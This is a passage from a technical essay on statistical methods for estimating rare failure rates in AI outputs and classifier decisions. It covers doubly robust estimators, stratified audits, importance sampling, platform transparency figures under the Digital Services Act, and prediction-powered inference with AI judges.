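which is the difference estimator with estimated probabilities. Kang and Schafer (2008), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, point out that Robins and colleagues found it independently of Cassel's group and in a more general form that also covers regression coefficients. The two literatures stayed apart for a long time. In 2011, Lumley and colleagues searched a large citation database for papers that cited both the 1994 article and either of two leading articles on survey calibration, and found none.

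Bang and Robins (2005), in *Doubly Robust Estimation in Missing Data and Causal Inference Models*, credit Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with showing in 1999 that the estimator is *doubly robust*, meaning it approaches the true value as the data grow, as long as either the review probabilities or the predictions are right.

To see why, take all outputs with the same recorded features, such as score and length. Let π be their true chance of a completed review and μ their true failure rate, and let π̂ and m be the values that the analyst uses. Assume that reviews are missing at random given those features, so that a failure is as likely to get a review as an acceptable output of the same kind. The average of δᵢ · yᵢ is then π · μ, and each output contributes on average

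m + (π/π̂) · (μ − m)

Subtracting the true rate μ gives the bias:

bias = (m − μ) · (1 − π/π̂)

The first factor is zero if the predictions are right, and the second is zero if the probabilities are right. If both are slightly wrong, the bias is the product of two small numbers. For example, when the predictions are 0.1 percentage points too high and the probabilities are 10% too high, the estimate is off by only 0.009 percentage points.

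In a random audit the operator sets π, so the second factor is zero and the predictions affect only the standard error. The flagged outputs form a take-all stratum, where every output is reviewed and δᵢ and πᵢ are both 1. Each flagged output therefore contributes m + (y − m) = y, and the model's prediction for it has no effect on the estimate.

If nobody audits the unflagged outputs, δᵢ is 0 for all of them and each contributes only its prediction m. The estimate becomes 0.6% plus 0.98 times the average prediction. A model that predicts a failure rate of 0.1% for unflagged outputs gives 0.698%, and one that predicts 1% gives 1.58%. An operator cannot tell from the flagged reviews which estimate is closer to the truth, because any model fitted to them has to extrapolate to lower scores. Bang and Robins therefore require every unit to have a positive chance of being observed. Without reviews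 of unflagged outputs, the doubly robust formula gives no protection against a wrong model.

### When planned reviews go missing

The second protection helps when reviewers don't finish their assigned reviews. Suppose half of the 20,000 flagged outputs are short, with a failure rate of 20%, and half are long, with a failure rate of 40%. The reviewers complete all the short ones but only half of the long ones. They find 4,000 failures in 15,000 reviews. Scaling this up to 20,000 outputs gives 5,333 failures instead of 6,000, and the overall estimate falls to 0.729%.

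The operator can correct this by giving each long output double weight or by predicting the outcomes of the missing reviews from length. The augmented estimator does both, and it gives the right answer if either part is right:

| Predicted failure rate | Assumed chance of a completed review | Estimated failures among flagged outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 20% short, 40% long (right) | 100% short, 50% long (right) | 6,000 |
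| 20% short, 40% long (right) | 75% for all (wrong) | 6,000 |
| 30% for all (wrong) | 100% short, 50% long (right) | 6,000 |
| 30% for all (wrong) | 75% for all (wrong) | 5,333 |

The estimates in all four rows depend on the assumption that reviews are missing at random among outputs of the same length. They can all be wrong if reviewers tend to abandon the long transcripts in which an error is hard to pin down. Without this assumption, the 5,000 unfinished reviews could contain anywhere from 0 to 5,000 failures, so the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.60% to 1.10%. The width of that range is eight times the standard error from the audit. Lumley and colleagues warn that when data are missing for unknown reasons, the unknown bias is typically much larger than any gain in precision from better weights.

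Following up a random sample of the unfinished reviews is safer than modeling them. Hansen and Hurwitz did this with people who had not returned their forms. If a second reviewer completes a random 500 of the 5,000 unfinished reviews, each represents ten, and the selection probabilities are known again.

### When both models are wrong

Bang and Robins acknowledge that models of missing data are never exactly right in practice, but they recommend routine use of doubly robust estimators because an analyst then has two chances to get a model nearly right. They tested the idea on 1,000 simulated samples of 500 people each, with a true average of 1, and made models "wrong" by giving them the wrong variables.

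| Method | What was right | Bias | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting | Probabilities | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Weighting | Nothing | −0.31 | 0.12 |
| Prediction only | Predictions | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Prediction only | Nothing | −0.36 | 0.12 |
| Doubly robust | Both | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | Probabilities only | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| Doubly robust | Predictions only | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Doubly robust | Nothing | −0.32 | 0.12 |

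When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimate was about as bad as the other two. Good predictions cut the variance by almost two thirds compared with weighting, and adding a wrong model of the probabilities to them did not make the estimate worse.

Kang and Schafer built a simulation that gave a much worse result. The true average was 210, and about half of the outcomes were missing. The analyst saw only distorted versions of the variables that determined the outcomes and which ones were missing, but the resulting models looked trustworthy. In one sample, the predictions explained 81% of the variation in the observed outcomes, and the usual checks found few problems. With samples of 1,000 and both models wrong, the typical (root-mean-square) error was 1.7 for prediction alone, 12 for weighting and 157 for the doubly robust estimate. They concluded that, in at least some settings,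 using two wrong models is no better than using one.

The formula for the bias explains the difference between the two simulations. If the analyst's π̂ is a tenth of the true π, the factor 1 − π/π̂ is −9, so the estimate is wrong by nine times the prediction error. In Kang and Schafer's samples, a few people with a tiny estimated chance of responding received very large weights. Extreme samples were only part of the problem, since the doubly robust estimate had a median error of 5.3, compared with 1.15 for prediction alone. Sorting people into five classes by estimated probability and using the average within each class made weighting much safer, with a typical error of 3.2.

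An operator who draws the audit at random avoids this danger, because no weight can exceed 196 unless reviews go missing. If some do, the simulations support estimating completion rates for a few broad groups rather than for each output separately.

Bang and Robins also suggest comparing the doubly robust estimate with estimates from prediction alone and weighting alone. In a random audit the review probabilities are known, so a large gap between the doubly robust estimate and the average prediction is evidence that the predictions are wrong. The check can miss problems when the operator has estimated the review probabilities too, because two wrong models can happen to agree.

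### Everyone above the threshold and a random share below

In two-phase surveys, researchers typically interview everyone who screens positive and a random share of the rest, according to *Prevalence Estimators in Two-Phase Studies* (Vilagut, Martinez-Alonso and colleagues, 2006). In *Estimating Disease Prevalence in Two-Phase Studies*, Alonzo and Pepe (2003) simulated this design to find the best of three ways to analyze its results. The first, imputation, fits a model to the people with a definitive diagnosis and uses its predictions for people without one, or for everyone. The second, re-weighting, is inverse-probability weighting. The third is the augmented estimator, which they call semiparametric efficient.

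Alonzo and Pepe preferred the augmented estimator because it was about as efficient as imputation and the other re-weighting methods, more robust, and easy to compute. Its possible gain over weighting is limited in this design, because everyone above the threshold has a diagnosis and contributes no sampling error. The screening score can help only among people below the threshold, whose scores are all fairly low.

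The running example shows how a wrong model can bias imputation in this design. The 25,000 reviews contain about 6,010 failures, and all but 10 of them are among the flagged outputs, so a model fitted to the reviews without weights will mostly reflect flagged outputs. Suppose its predictions add up to 5,995 failures in the flagged stratum and 15 in the audit. The total is correct because the two errors of five failures cancel, but they no longer cancel when the predictions are extended to the whole log. Fifteen failures in 5,000 audits is a rate of 0.3%, which amounts to 2,940 failures in the whole unflagged stratum instead of 1,960. Averaging the predictions over the log therefore gives a failure rate of 0.894%, which is 12% too high. The augmented estimator adds the 5 failures missing from the flagged stratum and subtracts 5 × 196 for the audit, which returns the estimate to 0.796%.

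Alonzo and Pepe then used the augmented estimator to examine how common depression was among adolescents in the Great Smoky Mountains Study, a survey in western North Carolina. Participants took an inexpensive screening test, and the survey selected those who scored above a threshold and some who scored below it for a definitive diagnosis.

In any survey of this kind, some people may drop out before the diagnosis. Suppose a survey screens 4,000 adolescents, and 1,000 screen positive. It selects all 1,000 positives and 300 of the 3,000 negatives for a diagnostic assessment. Only 750 of the positives and 200 of the negatives complete the assessment, which finds depression in 60 of those positives and 2 of those negatives.

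An analyst who uses the planned weights of 1 and 10 and divides by 4,000 counts everyone with a missing assessment as healthy and estimates a prevalence of 2%. Weights based on the completed assessments, 1,000/750 and 3,000/200, give an estimate of 2.75%.

The higher figure is right only if the people who dropped out were like the others in their group, but depression might make people less likely to take part. Using recorded information about each person, such as the exact screening score, can make this assumption more plausible, and the augmented estimator can use that information in both of its models. Gao (2000) compared several other methods for the same problem in *Estimating disease prevalence from two-phase surveys with non-response at the second phase*.

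### Using the score to choose what to review

The score can also guide the choice of outputs to review. Rosén (2000), in *Generalized regression estimation and Pareto πps*, recounts that Cassel and colleagues first presented the difference estimator as half of an optimal strategy. The other half was to draw each item with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of its outcome around the prediction. Rosén observes that later researchers put much effort into the estimator but little into how to choose the items.

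Gilbert, Yu and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Optimal auxiliary-covariate-based two-phase sampling design for semiparametric efficient estimation of a mean*, brought the two halves together for clinical trials and allowed for unequal costs. Let σᵢ² be the variance of the outcome among outputs with the same score as output i, and let cᵢ be the cost of reviewing it. When the predictions are accurate, the part of the variance that the operator can influence is proportional to Σ σᵢ²/πᵢ, while the expected cost of the reviews is Σ cᵢπᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz argument behind Rao's rule applies again and gives

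πᵢ proportional to √(σᵢ²/cᵢ)

with every output whose probability would exceed 1 going into a take-all stratum. This is Neyman's rule for unequal costs with the strata made as narrow as the score allows. Gilbert and colleagues readily acknowledge the debt to survey statistics. One of their results is Cochran's formula with a minimum sample size added, and two others translate results from a 1992 textbook by Särndal, Swensson and Wretman.

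For an output that either fails or does not, σᵢ² is mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) if the prediction is accurate. If all outputs cost the same to review, one with a 50% chance of failure should be reviewed about 16 times as often as one with a 0.1% chance, even though it is 500 times as likely to be a failure. For estimating the failure rate, an output that is 99% certain to be a failure needs no more review than one that is 99% certain to be acceptable.

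Here is what different rules do with the 5,000 audits of unflagged outputs, if the reviewers still read every flagged one:

| Chance of an audit | Near misses read | Other unflagged outputs read | Standard error (percentage points) | Failures found in the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all | 500 | 4,500 | 0.062 | 10 |
| Proportional to √(m(1 − m)) | 1,250 | 3,750 | 0.055 | 17 |
| Proportional to m | 2,500 | 2,500 | 0.062 | 28 |

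The square-root rule reduces the standard error by about a tenth, which would otherwise take about 1,250 more audits. Choosing outputs in proportion to their predicted risk finds almost three times as many failures as an equal-chance audit, but the estimate is no more accurate. This is true for rare failures in general, because the extra reviews of risky outputs leave too few for the low-scoring majority.

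The rule is also risky when predictions are zero or close to it. A prediction of exactly zero gives an output no chance of review, and the estimate then depends on the model alone. Very small probabilities are allowed, but a failure found in an output with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection can add as much as a full percentage point to the log's estimated failure rate. Gilbert and colleagues advise plotting the probabilities to check for values near zero, and an operator can set a minimum.

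### What limits the gain

Gilbert and colleagues designed their method for a trial of HIV vaccines. The trial's cheap measurement was the number of viral protein fragments, out of a standard set of 1,280, to which a volunteer's immune cells reacted. The expensive measurement weighted each reaction by its importance, and determining that importance could require many more laboratory tests. In data from an earlier trial, the cheap measurement explained 79% of the variation in the expensive one, after the researchers removed an extreme outlier.

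Choosing volunteers with the best probabilities improved efficiency by 0% to 24% over simple random selection with the same estimator. With a fixed total budget, the gain was 4% to 9%. The rule helps only as far as √(σ²/c) differs between people. Volunteers with more reactions had more variable outcomes, a reason to measure more of them, but they also cost more to measure, and the two effects largely canceled. The 24% gain came from a calculation in which everyone cost the same. The same canceling could happen with an AI log if the outputs that are hardest to predict are also the longest to read.

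Choosing carefully which outputs to review helps less when the predictor is good, because the estimator already removes most of the uncertainty, whichever outputs are reviewed. In their simulations, the researchers could measure the expensive outcome for only 10% of people. In theory, the best selection probabilities would cut the variance by 48% compared with a simple random choice if the cheap measurement explained a fifth of the variation, and by 35% if it explained four fifths.

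The operator also has to estimate σᵢ² from earlier data, and the predictions from the reviews themselves. In simulated studies of 1,000 people, with about 100 expensive measurements, a pilot of 50 people was almost as good as one of 200, and a somewhat wrong formula for the variance made the results only a little worse. In studies of 200 people, with about 20 expensive measurements, the theoretically optimal design did much worse than simple random sampling when the researchers fitted the predictions by ordinary least squares and the predictor was weak or moderate. With the weakest predictor, it did worse than ignoring the cheap measurement.

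The problem arose because a regression line fitted to 20 measurements was sometimes badly wrong. A regression method that resists outliers largely solved it. A simpler design, which divided people into four groups by the cheap measurement and used one probability for each group, also largely solved it, and in small studies it generally did about as well as the full method. An audit with 5,000 reviews but only ten failures likewise contains little information about how the failure rate changes with the score. Its operator should probably divide the unflagged outputs into two or three broad score bands and sample each at its own fixed rate.

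## 2010 to 2026: rare violations on platforms and rare classifier errors

By 2010, spam filters and similar classifiers were making millions of decisions, and people could check only a tiny share of them. Psychiatric surveys had used questionnaires to count people who were ill, whereas engineers testing a spam filter wanted to count the filter's own mistakes. The filter's scores could help, because a good filter makes most of its mistakes on emails with middling scores.

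### Sampling by the classifier's own score

Sawade, Landwehr and colleagues (2010), in *Active Risk Estimation*, used *importance sampling*, which means drawing some items more often than others and weighting each one by the inverse of its chance. Let eᵢ be the predicted chance that the classifier is wrong about item i, according to its own score, and let r be the average of eᵢ over all items. They derived that the best chance of drawing item i is

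qᵢ proportional to √((1 − 2r) · eᵢ + r²)

The estimated error rate is the weighted number of mistakes divided by the sum of the weights, as in the Hájek estimator. The r² in the formula gives every item some chance of selection, even one with a predicted error of zero. If r is 2.45%, an email with a predicted error of 50% is about 28 times as likely to enter the sample as one with a predicted error of zero. A sampled email with a predicted error of zero therefore gets about 28 times as much weight.

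Sawade and colleagues trained a filter on emails that a provider had received up to February 2008 and tested it on later ones. It misclassified 2.45% of these. Over 1,000 repetitions, 70 labels chosen by the formula gave about as accurate an estimate of this error rate as 200 labels chosen at random. A companion paper, *Active Estimation of F-Measures* (Sawade, Landwehr and Scheffer, 2010), extended the method to the F-measure, which combines precision and recall in one number.

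How much importance sampling helps depends on the classifier's scores. With a naive Bayes classifier that was sometimes wrong with extreme confidence, importance sampling was less accurate than random sampling. The sample rarely included the classifier's confident mistakes, and each one it did include carried a large weight. Choi and colleagues found that language models can be just as overconfident.

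### Where to draw the boundaries

Bad scores do less harm to a stratified estimate, because the labels within each stratum measure its actual error rate. Kumar and Raj (2016), in *Classifier Risk Estimation under Limited Labeling Resources*, sorted items by the classifier's confidence, cut them into 2 to 10 strata, sampled at random from each and weighted each stratum's result by its share of the items. They tried seven ways of placing the boundaries between strata and three ways of dividing the labels among them.

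On the largest of their three test sets, about 700,000 texts, a random sample needed 284 labels to estimate the classifier's accuracy with an average error of one percentage point. Proportional allocation needed 218, and equal numbers from every stratum needed only 118. The savings for all three sets, each with boundaries that suited it, were:

| Test set | Proportional | Equal numbers | Near-optimal, from a pilot |
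|---|---|---|---|
| rcv1 (texts) | 23% | 58.5% | 59% |
| epsilon (benchmark data) | 12.5% | 16% | 23% |
| news20 (texts) | 16% | 22% | 27% |

Sampling the same number of items from every stratum can make the estimate worse than random sampling does, as happened on epsilon with six of the seven ways of placing the boundaries. Equal numbers work well only when a stratum's share times its standard deviation (WₕSₕ) is about the same for every stratum, because Neyman allocation would then assign equal numbers too.

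A popular rule from 1959 tries to draw strata so that the product of a stratum's share of the items and its standard deviation is about the same for every stratum. Suppose a narrow stratum covers a range of scores of width d, in which the scores have density f. Its share of the items is about f · d, and the standard deviation of its scores is proportional to d, so the product is proportional to f · d², which is the square of √f · d. If we add up √f along the scale of scores and cut the total into equal steps, every stratum therefore gets about the same product. However, the rule uses the spread of the scores, while the operator needs the spread of the failures. Kumar and Raj point out that it works well only when scores and failures are closely correlated.

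None of the seven rules was best in every case. Strata of equal width did well on rcv1 with proportional allocation, but were the worst choice on epsilon with near-optimal allocation. Adding strata did not always help, and beyond a certain number it made little difference. Stratification helped most when the classifier was accurate. Kumar and Raj left test sets with very rare labels as an open problem.

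### One match among thousands

Marchant and Rubinstein (2017) studied an extreme case of that problem in *In Search of an Entity Resolution OASIS*. Entity resolution software identifies pairs of database records that describe the same thing, such as one product listed by two shops. One of their test sets had only 200 matches among 676,267 pairs.

When positives are rare, recall is much harder to estimate than accuracy. In *Needle in a Haystack* (2020), Marchant and Rubinstein show that with n random labels, the variance of estimated recall is R(1 − R)/(n · ε), where ε is the share of all items that are truly positive, including those the classifier misses. The variance of estimated accuracy has no ε in the denominator. For a very large log with the rates of the running example, estimating the detector's accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point would take about 160 random reviews,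 while estimating its recall with the same standard error would take about 233,000.

Their 2017 method, OASIS, first divides the pairs into strata with the √f rule. It estimates each stratum's match rate from the scores, then updates the estimates after every label and shifts the sampling toward the pairs that matter most for the F-measure. Each draw also has a one in a thousand chance of being made at random from the whole pool, so every pair can be selected. Marchant and Rubinstein report that OASIS cut the number of labels by up to 83% with no loss of accuracy. Stratified sampling with proportional allocation did little better than random sampling. All the methods did about equally well on a set of tweets with equal numbers of positives and negatives.

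OASIS uses earlier results to adjust later draws, which would bias the estimate if the analyst kept the original weights. It therefore calculates the probability of each draw beforehand and uses that probability to weight the label, so the estimate still approaches the true value as labels accumulate.

The 2020 version groups similar strata in a tree, so a label in one stratum is also used to update the guesses for its neighbors. After 2,000 labels, it had or tied for the lowest error on six of seven test sets. It can also estimate precision and recall at many thresholds at once. With 5,000 labels on one set of product listings, importance sampling gave precision-recall curves good enough for choosing a threshold, while the curves from random samples varied too much to be useful.

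### "Accuracy" in the Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, requires online platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, asked what a platform should measure to comply.

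Accuracy, in the literal sense, is the share of all decisions that are correct, and it is nearly meaningless when violations are rare. The detector in the running example is 98.4% accurate, but a detector that flagged nothing would be 99.2% accurate. Wei and colleagues built a filter that removes comments containing any of ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, 5.9% of which were toxic. The filter was nearly 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments.

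They argue that "accuracy" in the Act should mean precision and recall. Every false positive interferes with someone's freedom of expression, and every false negative leaves illegal content, such as hate speech, in place. Reporting precision and recall separately shows whether a platform removes too much or too little, which a single figure would not show.

Estimating recall takes far more labels than estimating precision, because violations are rare among the content the filter left up. To get within 20% of a rate p with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about 96 · (1 − p)/p labels. That is 2,247 labels for the comments the keyword filter left up, 4.1% of which were toxic, and about 48,000 for the unflagged outputs in the running example.

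Wei and colleagues then trained a language model, RoBERTa, to score the remaining comments for toxicity and used the scores to form strata. With eight strata and a pilot of 50 labels in each, 940 labels were enough instead of 2,247. With scores from a much simpler model based only on which words occur, 1,242 were enough. With perfect knowledge of where to set the boundaries between strata and how to divide the labels among them, 353 would have been enough.

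In their simulations, strata with equal numbers of comments worked better than strata of equal width on the score scale. If the best allocation were known, adding strata would keep reducing the number of labels needed. In practice each stratum needs its own pilot sample, so too many strata waste labels. When violations are rarer, larger pilots help but extra strata do not, because they leave too few labels in each stratum to estimate how much it varies.

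Equal-sized strata also lose little precision when their boundaries are imperfect. If the operator in the running example cuts the unflagged outputs into eight equal groups by score, the top group of 122,500 contains all 98,000 near misses and 24,500 others. With 5,000 audits divided by Neyman's rule, the standard error is 0.056 percentage points, compared with 0.055 for a boundary in exactly the right place and 0.062 without strata. If the operator instead takes 625 outputs from each group, the standard error is again 0.062, so nearly all of the gain comes from sampling the top group more heavily.

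### Personal attacks on Reddit

Wei and colleagues estimated recall for personal attacks in six Reddit communities in December 2022 to show that a platform could report it. For each community, they scored up to 100,000 visible comments with a RoBERTa model trained on a different community, divided the comments into eight equal strata and had an annotator label 50 from each stratum. At about 600 labels an hour, the 400 labels for each community take about 40 minutes.

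| Community | Attacks among 400 labeled comments | Rate among visible comments | Comments removed by moderators | Recall, if every removed comment was an attack | Labels that strata would save |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r/politics | 28 | 7.0% | 0.8% | 10% | 26% |
| r/AskReddit | 19 | 4.8% | 0.7% | 13% | 33% |
| r/wow | 17 | 4.3% | 0.8% | 15% | 15% |
| r/pcmasterrace | 16 | 4.0% | 0.9% | 18% | 42% |
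| r/sex | 12 | 3.0% | 2.1% | 41% | 30% |
| r/legaladvice | 6 | 1.5% | 7.7% | 84% | 33% |

The savings are relative to a random sample that estimates each rate to within 20%. They remained even though the model had been trained on comments from elsewhere.

The recall figures are much less reliable, because the study audited a random sample of the comments that stayed up but did not review the ones that were removed. The text of removed comments was often unavailable, so Wei and colleagues counted every removal as a personal attack, and they note that this gives only an upper bound on recall. The moderators of r/legaladvice also remove a lot of off-topic comments. If only a tenth of their removals were personal attacks, recall there would be about 34% instead of 84%.

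The published confidence intervals are also about 3.5 times too narrow for 400 labels. The interval for the rate in r/politics runs from 6.4% to 7.6%, but a count of 28 attacks can easily vary by 10 in either direction. A realistic interval for recall in r/politics is roughly 8% to 14%, not 9.2% to 10.7%. The gap between 28 attacks in r/politics and 19 in r/AskReddit could well be chance, although Wei and colleagues say that r/politics conclusively has the biggest problem of the six.

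### What platforms now report

Wei and colleagues know of three platforms, Facebook, YouTube and Snap, that publish a *prevalence* figure, the rate of violations in the content that people can still see. Facebook labels a sample of the content that people have seen and reports results such as 2 violations in 1,000. For an operator who blocks every flagged output, the equivalent figure is p₀, the failure rate among unflagged outputs. Prevalence and the number of correct removals together give an estimate of recall if both figures count the same thing. A prevalence based on views counts a popular post many times, so it cannot be combined directly with a count of removed posts.

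The law has since become more specific. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) sets out reporting templates that platforms have had to use since July 2025. Platforms must report accuracy, precision and recall, describe how they calculated them, and give a measure of how much users were exposed to violating content. The instructions for these indicators do not specify how to draw a sample, nor do they require a standard error. They also call for accuracy, precision and recall "for automatically removed content", although platforms cannot calculate recall from removed content alone.

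The first reports in this format were due at the end of February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026). In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026), Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci compared the reports of eight large platforms. The rules require platforms to break the figures down by language, but only four did. The comparison of the overall figures does not cover how each platform drew its samples, but the figures give some indication of this.

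Let A be accuracy, P precision, R recall and v the share of violations among the items that a platform used to calculate them. Every error is either a missed violation or a false alarm, so

1 − A = v · [(1 − R) + R · (1 − P)/P]

Solving for v shows what kind of items the platform must have measured, provided that all three figures come from the same items:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations (v) |
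|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | 3% to 11% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (above 100%) |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

TikTok's figures probably come from videos that users or software had already picked out as suspicious, since it is unlikely that 96% of all videos on the platform break its rules. Recall among such videos can be high even if the platform misses most violations, for the same reason that dividing 6,000 by 6,010 gave the detector in the running example a recall of 99.8%. Snapchat's three figures cannot all describe the same items, because a precision of 94% and a recall of 95% imply an accuracy of at least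 89%. They may be averages over different classifiers or countries.

YouTube's recall of 0.15% is much lower than the other platforms', but this may be because its sample more closely resembles everything on the platform. A system that removed nothing would match YouTube's accuracy of 98.9% on the same items. The samples differ too much to rank the platforms by these figures.

### When the log never stops

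Platforms and AI systems constantly produce new outputs, and their operators keep changing the detectors. The estimators still work, but they require better records than a one-time survey does. For every output, the operator should log the score, detector version, threshold and inclusion probability at the time of the draw.

Suppose the operator in the running example installs a better detector after the audit and runs it over the old log. It flags half of the 1,960 failures that the old detector missed, including 5 of the 10 in the audit. An analyst using the new flags might move those 5 into the flagged stratum and count each once instead of 196 times. The estimate would then drop from 0.796% to about 0.70%, although the log has not changed. The weight of a reviewed output depends on how it was drawn, so it must stay the same even if a later detector flags that output.

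The old reviews remain useful after such a change. Marchant and Rubinstein note that weighted labels can be used to estimate a different measure if the population is the same and every relevant item had a chance of selection. The operator can therefore use the old audit and its weights to estimate the new detector's recall on the old log. But a detector trained on the audited failures needs a fresh audit, because it may catch all 10 of those and few of the other 1,950.

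If the detector changes partway through a log, each version needs its own flagged and unflagged strata. Suppose the first 500,000 outputs go through the old detector, which misses 980 failures, and the next 500,000 go through a new one, which misses 490. Reviewers audit 4,000 unflagged outputs from the first half but only 1,000 from the second. On average, they find about 7.8 failures in the first sample and 1.0 in the second. Weighting the halves separately gives 980 + 490 = 1,470 missed failures, which is correct. Pooling them gives 8.8 failures in 5,000 audits, or about 1,760 missed failures, which is 20% too many. If both halves are audited at the same rate, pooling doesn't bias the total, but it still hides the detector's improvement.

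The operator should also draw the audit sample before anyone knows how the outputs turned out. Suppose users complain about a fifth of the missed failures, and the team leaves those outputs out of the audit because support staff have already dealt with them. The estimate then loses 392 failures. A sound alternative is to put all outputs with complaints, anywhere in the log, into a separate take-all stratum and audit a random sample of the rest. Assigning the random numbers as the system produces its outputs prevents most such problems, because the sample is then drawn before any complaint arrives.

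### Flags and a random sample in an audit of real AI outputs

The 2026 audit of the mental-health chatbot Ash, by Stamatis and colleagues, had both parts of the design but reported the two results without combining them. The published numbers are enough to do so. The 800 flagged conversations contained 3 failures. About 576 of the 600 randomly sampled conversations would have come from the 19,200 unflagged ones, and none of them was a failure. The combined estimate is therefore 3 failures in 20,000 conversations, or 0.015%, but with 95% confidence the unflagged conversations could still contain up to about 100 more. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the unflagged conversations. The 24 or so random draws that were already flagged did not reduce it, and the clinicians could instead have reviewed more unflagged conversations with scores just below the threshold.

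## 2023 to 2026: scores from AI judges as a guide to sampling and as a correction

An operator can use an AI judge's scores to decide which outputs people review and to correct the estimate after the reviews. Researchers developed methods for both uses between 2023 and 2026, often with formulas that survey statisticians already had. When failures are rare, using the scores to choose outputs for review helps far more than using them to correct the estimate.

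### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, wrote for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements. Treating the predictions as measurements gives a wrong answer if they are biased, and ignoring them wastes information. For a failure rate, their estimate is the average prediction m over the N scored outputs plus the average prediction error, y − m, over n outputs reviewed at random. The 95% confidence interval is

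p̂ ± 1.96 · √(σ²(y − m)/n + σ²(m)/N)

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in parentheses. The interval needs no assumption about how the judge works, provided that nobody trained it on the reviewed outputs. The same approach also covers medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients.

A tuned version called PPI++, also from 2023, adds a weight λ for the predictions:

p̂ = ȳ + λ · (average m over all scored outputs − average m over the reviewed ones)

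Here ȳ is the failure rate among the reviewed outputs. Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores. The best value of λ is the covariance of y and m divided by the variance of m. This ratio is close to zero if the judge is useless.

Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, found that these formulas are identical to those of survey sampling. The original method is the difference estimator that Cassel and colleagues studied in 1976, and PPI++ is the regression estimator, with λ as the slope. Mozer criticizes the AI literature for not fully acknowledging this. That is a little unfair to Angelopoulos and colleagues, who wrote in their first paper that their estimate of a mean is the difference estimator. But researchers in the two fields have mostly continued to work separately, and Mozer lists survey sampling tools that users of the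 new method could have borrowed, such as calibration and Neyman allocation.

The formulas agree, but they rest on different assumptions about what is random. A survey statistician treats the outputs in the log as fixed and only the draw of the sample as random, and estimates the failure rate of that log. Prediction-powered inference treats the outputs as random draws from a process and estimates the failure rate of the process. This is again Deming's distinction between enumerative and analytic studies. In the running example, the choice barely affects the standard error, which is 0.0618 percentage points for the log and 0.0624 for the process behind it, assuming that process doesn't change.

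In a survey, the scored outputs that nobody reviews are the rest of a complete list, so the average prediction is known exactly and the term σ²(m)/N disappears. In prediction-powered inference, they are another sample, which may not even overlap with the reviewed outputs. For example, an operator could review outputs from March and apply the correction to scores from June. The result is right only if the judge makes the same errors in both months, and Mozer points out that companies often update their language models without notice.

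Applying the same correction to every group can also bias comparisons between groups. Suppose the judge overstates the old model's failure rate by one point and the new model's by three, and the operator has reviewed equal numbers of outputs from each. A pooled correction subtracts two points from both, which makes the new model look two points worse relative to the old one than it is. More reviews don't remove this bias, because the pooled correction estimates the judge's average error across both models, not its error on each. Mozer proposes calculating a separate correction for each group.

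### How little a correction removes when failures are rare

Suppose an AI judge scores the 980,000 unflagged outputs in the running example and separates failures from the rest better than the detector did. It puts 49,000 outputs near the threshold, and 3% of these fail, as do about 0.053% of the other 931,000. The near-threshold group makes up 5% of the unflagged outputs but contains 1,470 of the 1,960 missed failures.

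That looks like a very useful score. As a correction, it does almost nothing. The variance of the outcome among unflagged outputs is 0.002 × 0.998, or 0.001996, and we can split it into two parts:

between the groups: 0.05 × 0.95 × (0.03 − 0.00053)² = 0.000041

within the groups: 0.05 × 0.03 × 0.97 + 0.95 × 0.00053 × 0.99947 = 0.001955

A correction based on the judge's scores can remove only the variance between groups, which is 2% of the total. With 5,000 outputs sampled for audit with equal probability, it reduces the standard error from 0.062 to 0.061 percentage points. Even near the threshold, 97% of outputs are acceptable, so the scores help narrow down where the failures are but don't show which outputs failed.

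Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for how many human reviews a judge can save. Let n* be the number of reviews that a plain random sample would need, and let ρ be the correlation between the predictions and the human ratings. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number of reviews needed with N judged outputs:

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1)/(1 − ρ²)]

If n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7, a judge that rates 2,000 outputs reduces the reviews needed to 65. Rating more outputs hardly helps after that, because the number of reviews, n, cannot fall below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. In the running example ρ² is only 0.021, so matching 5,000 plain audits would still take about 4,900 reviews.

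### Letting the score decide what people read

The operator can also use the same score to divide the audits. The standard deviation of the outcome is 0.171 near the threshold and 0.023 elsewhere, so Neyman allocation assigns about 1,400 audits to the 49,000 near-threshold outputs and 3,600 to the rest. Each audited output then represents about 35 outputs in the first group and 259 in the second. Compared with drawing all 5,000 audits at equal chance, this cuts the variance by 54% and lowers the standard error to 0.042 percentage points. About 2,300 audits divided this way would be as accurate as 5,000 drawn at equal chance. The 5,000 divided audits also find about 44 failures instead of 10.

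Once the operator has done this, the correction does not change the estimate, because the prediction is the same for every output in a group.

Kim found much smaller savings from unequal allocation, at most 12.9% of the reviews in calculations with two strata. The savings are smaller because Kim assumes that the human ratings vary equally in both strata, although the judge predicts them better in one than in the other. In the running example, the saving arises because the variance is 55 times as high near the threshold as elsewhere.

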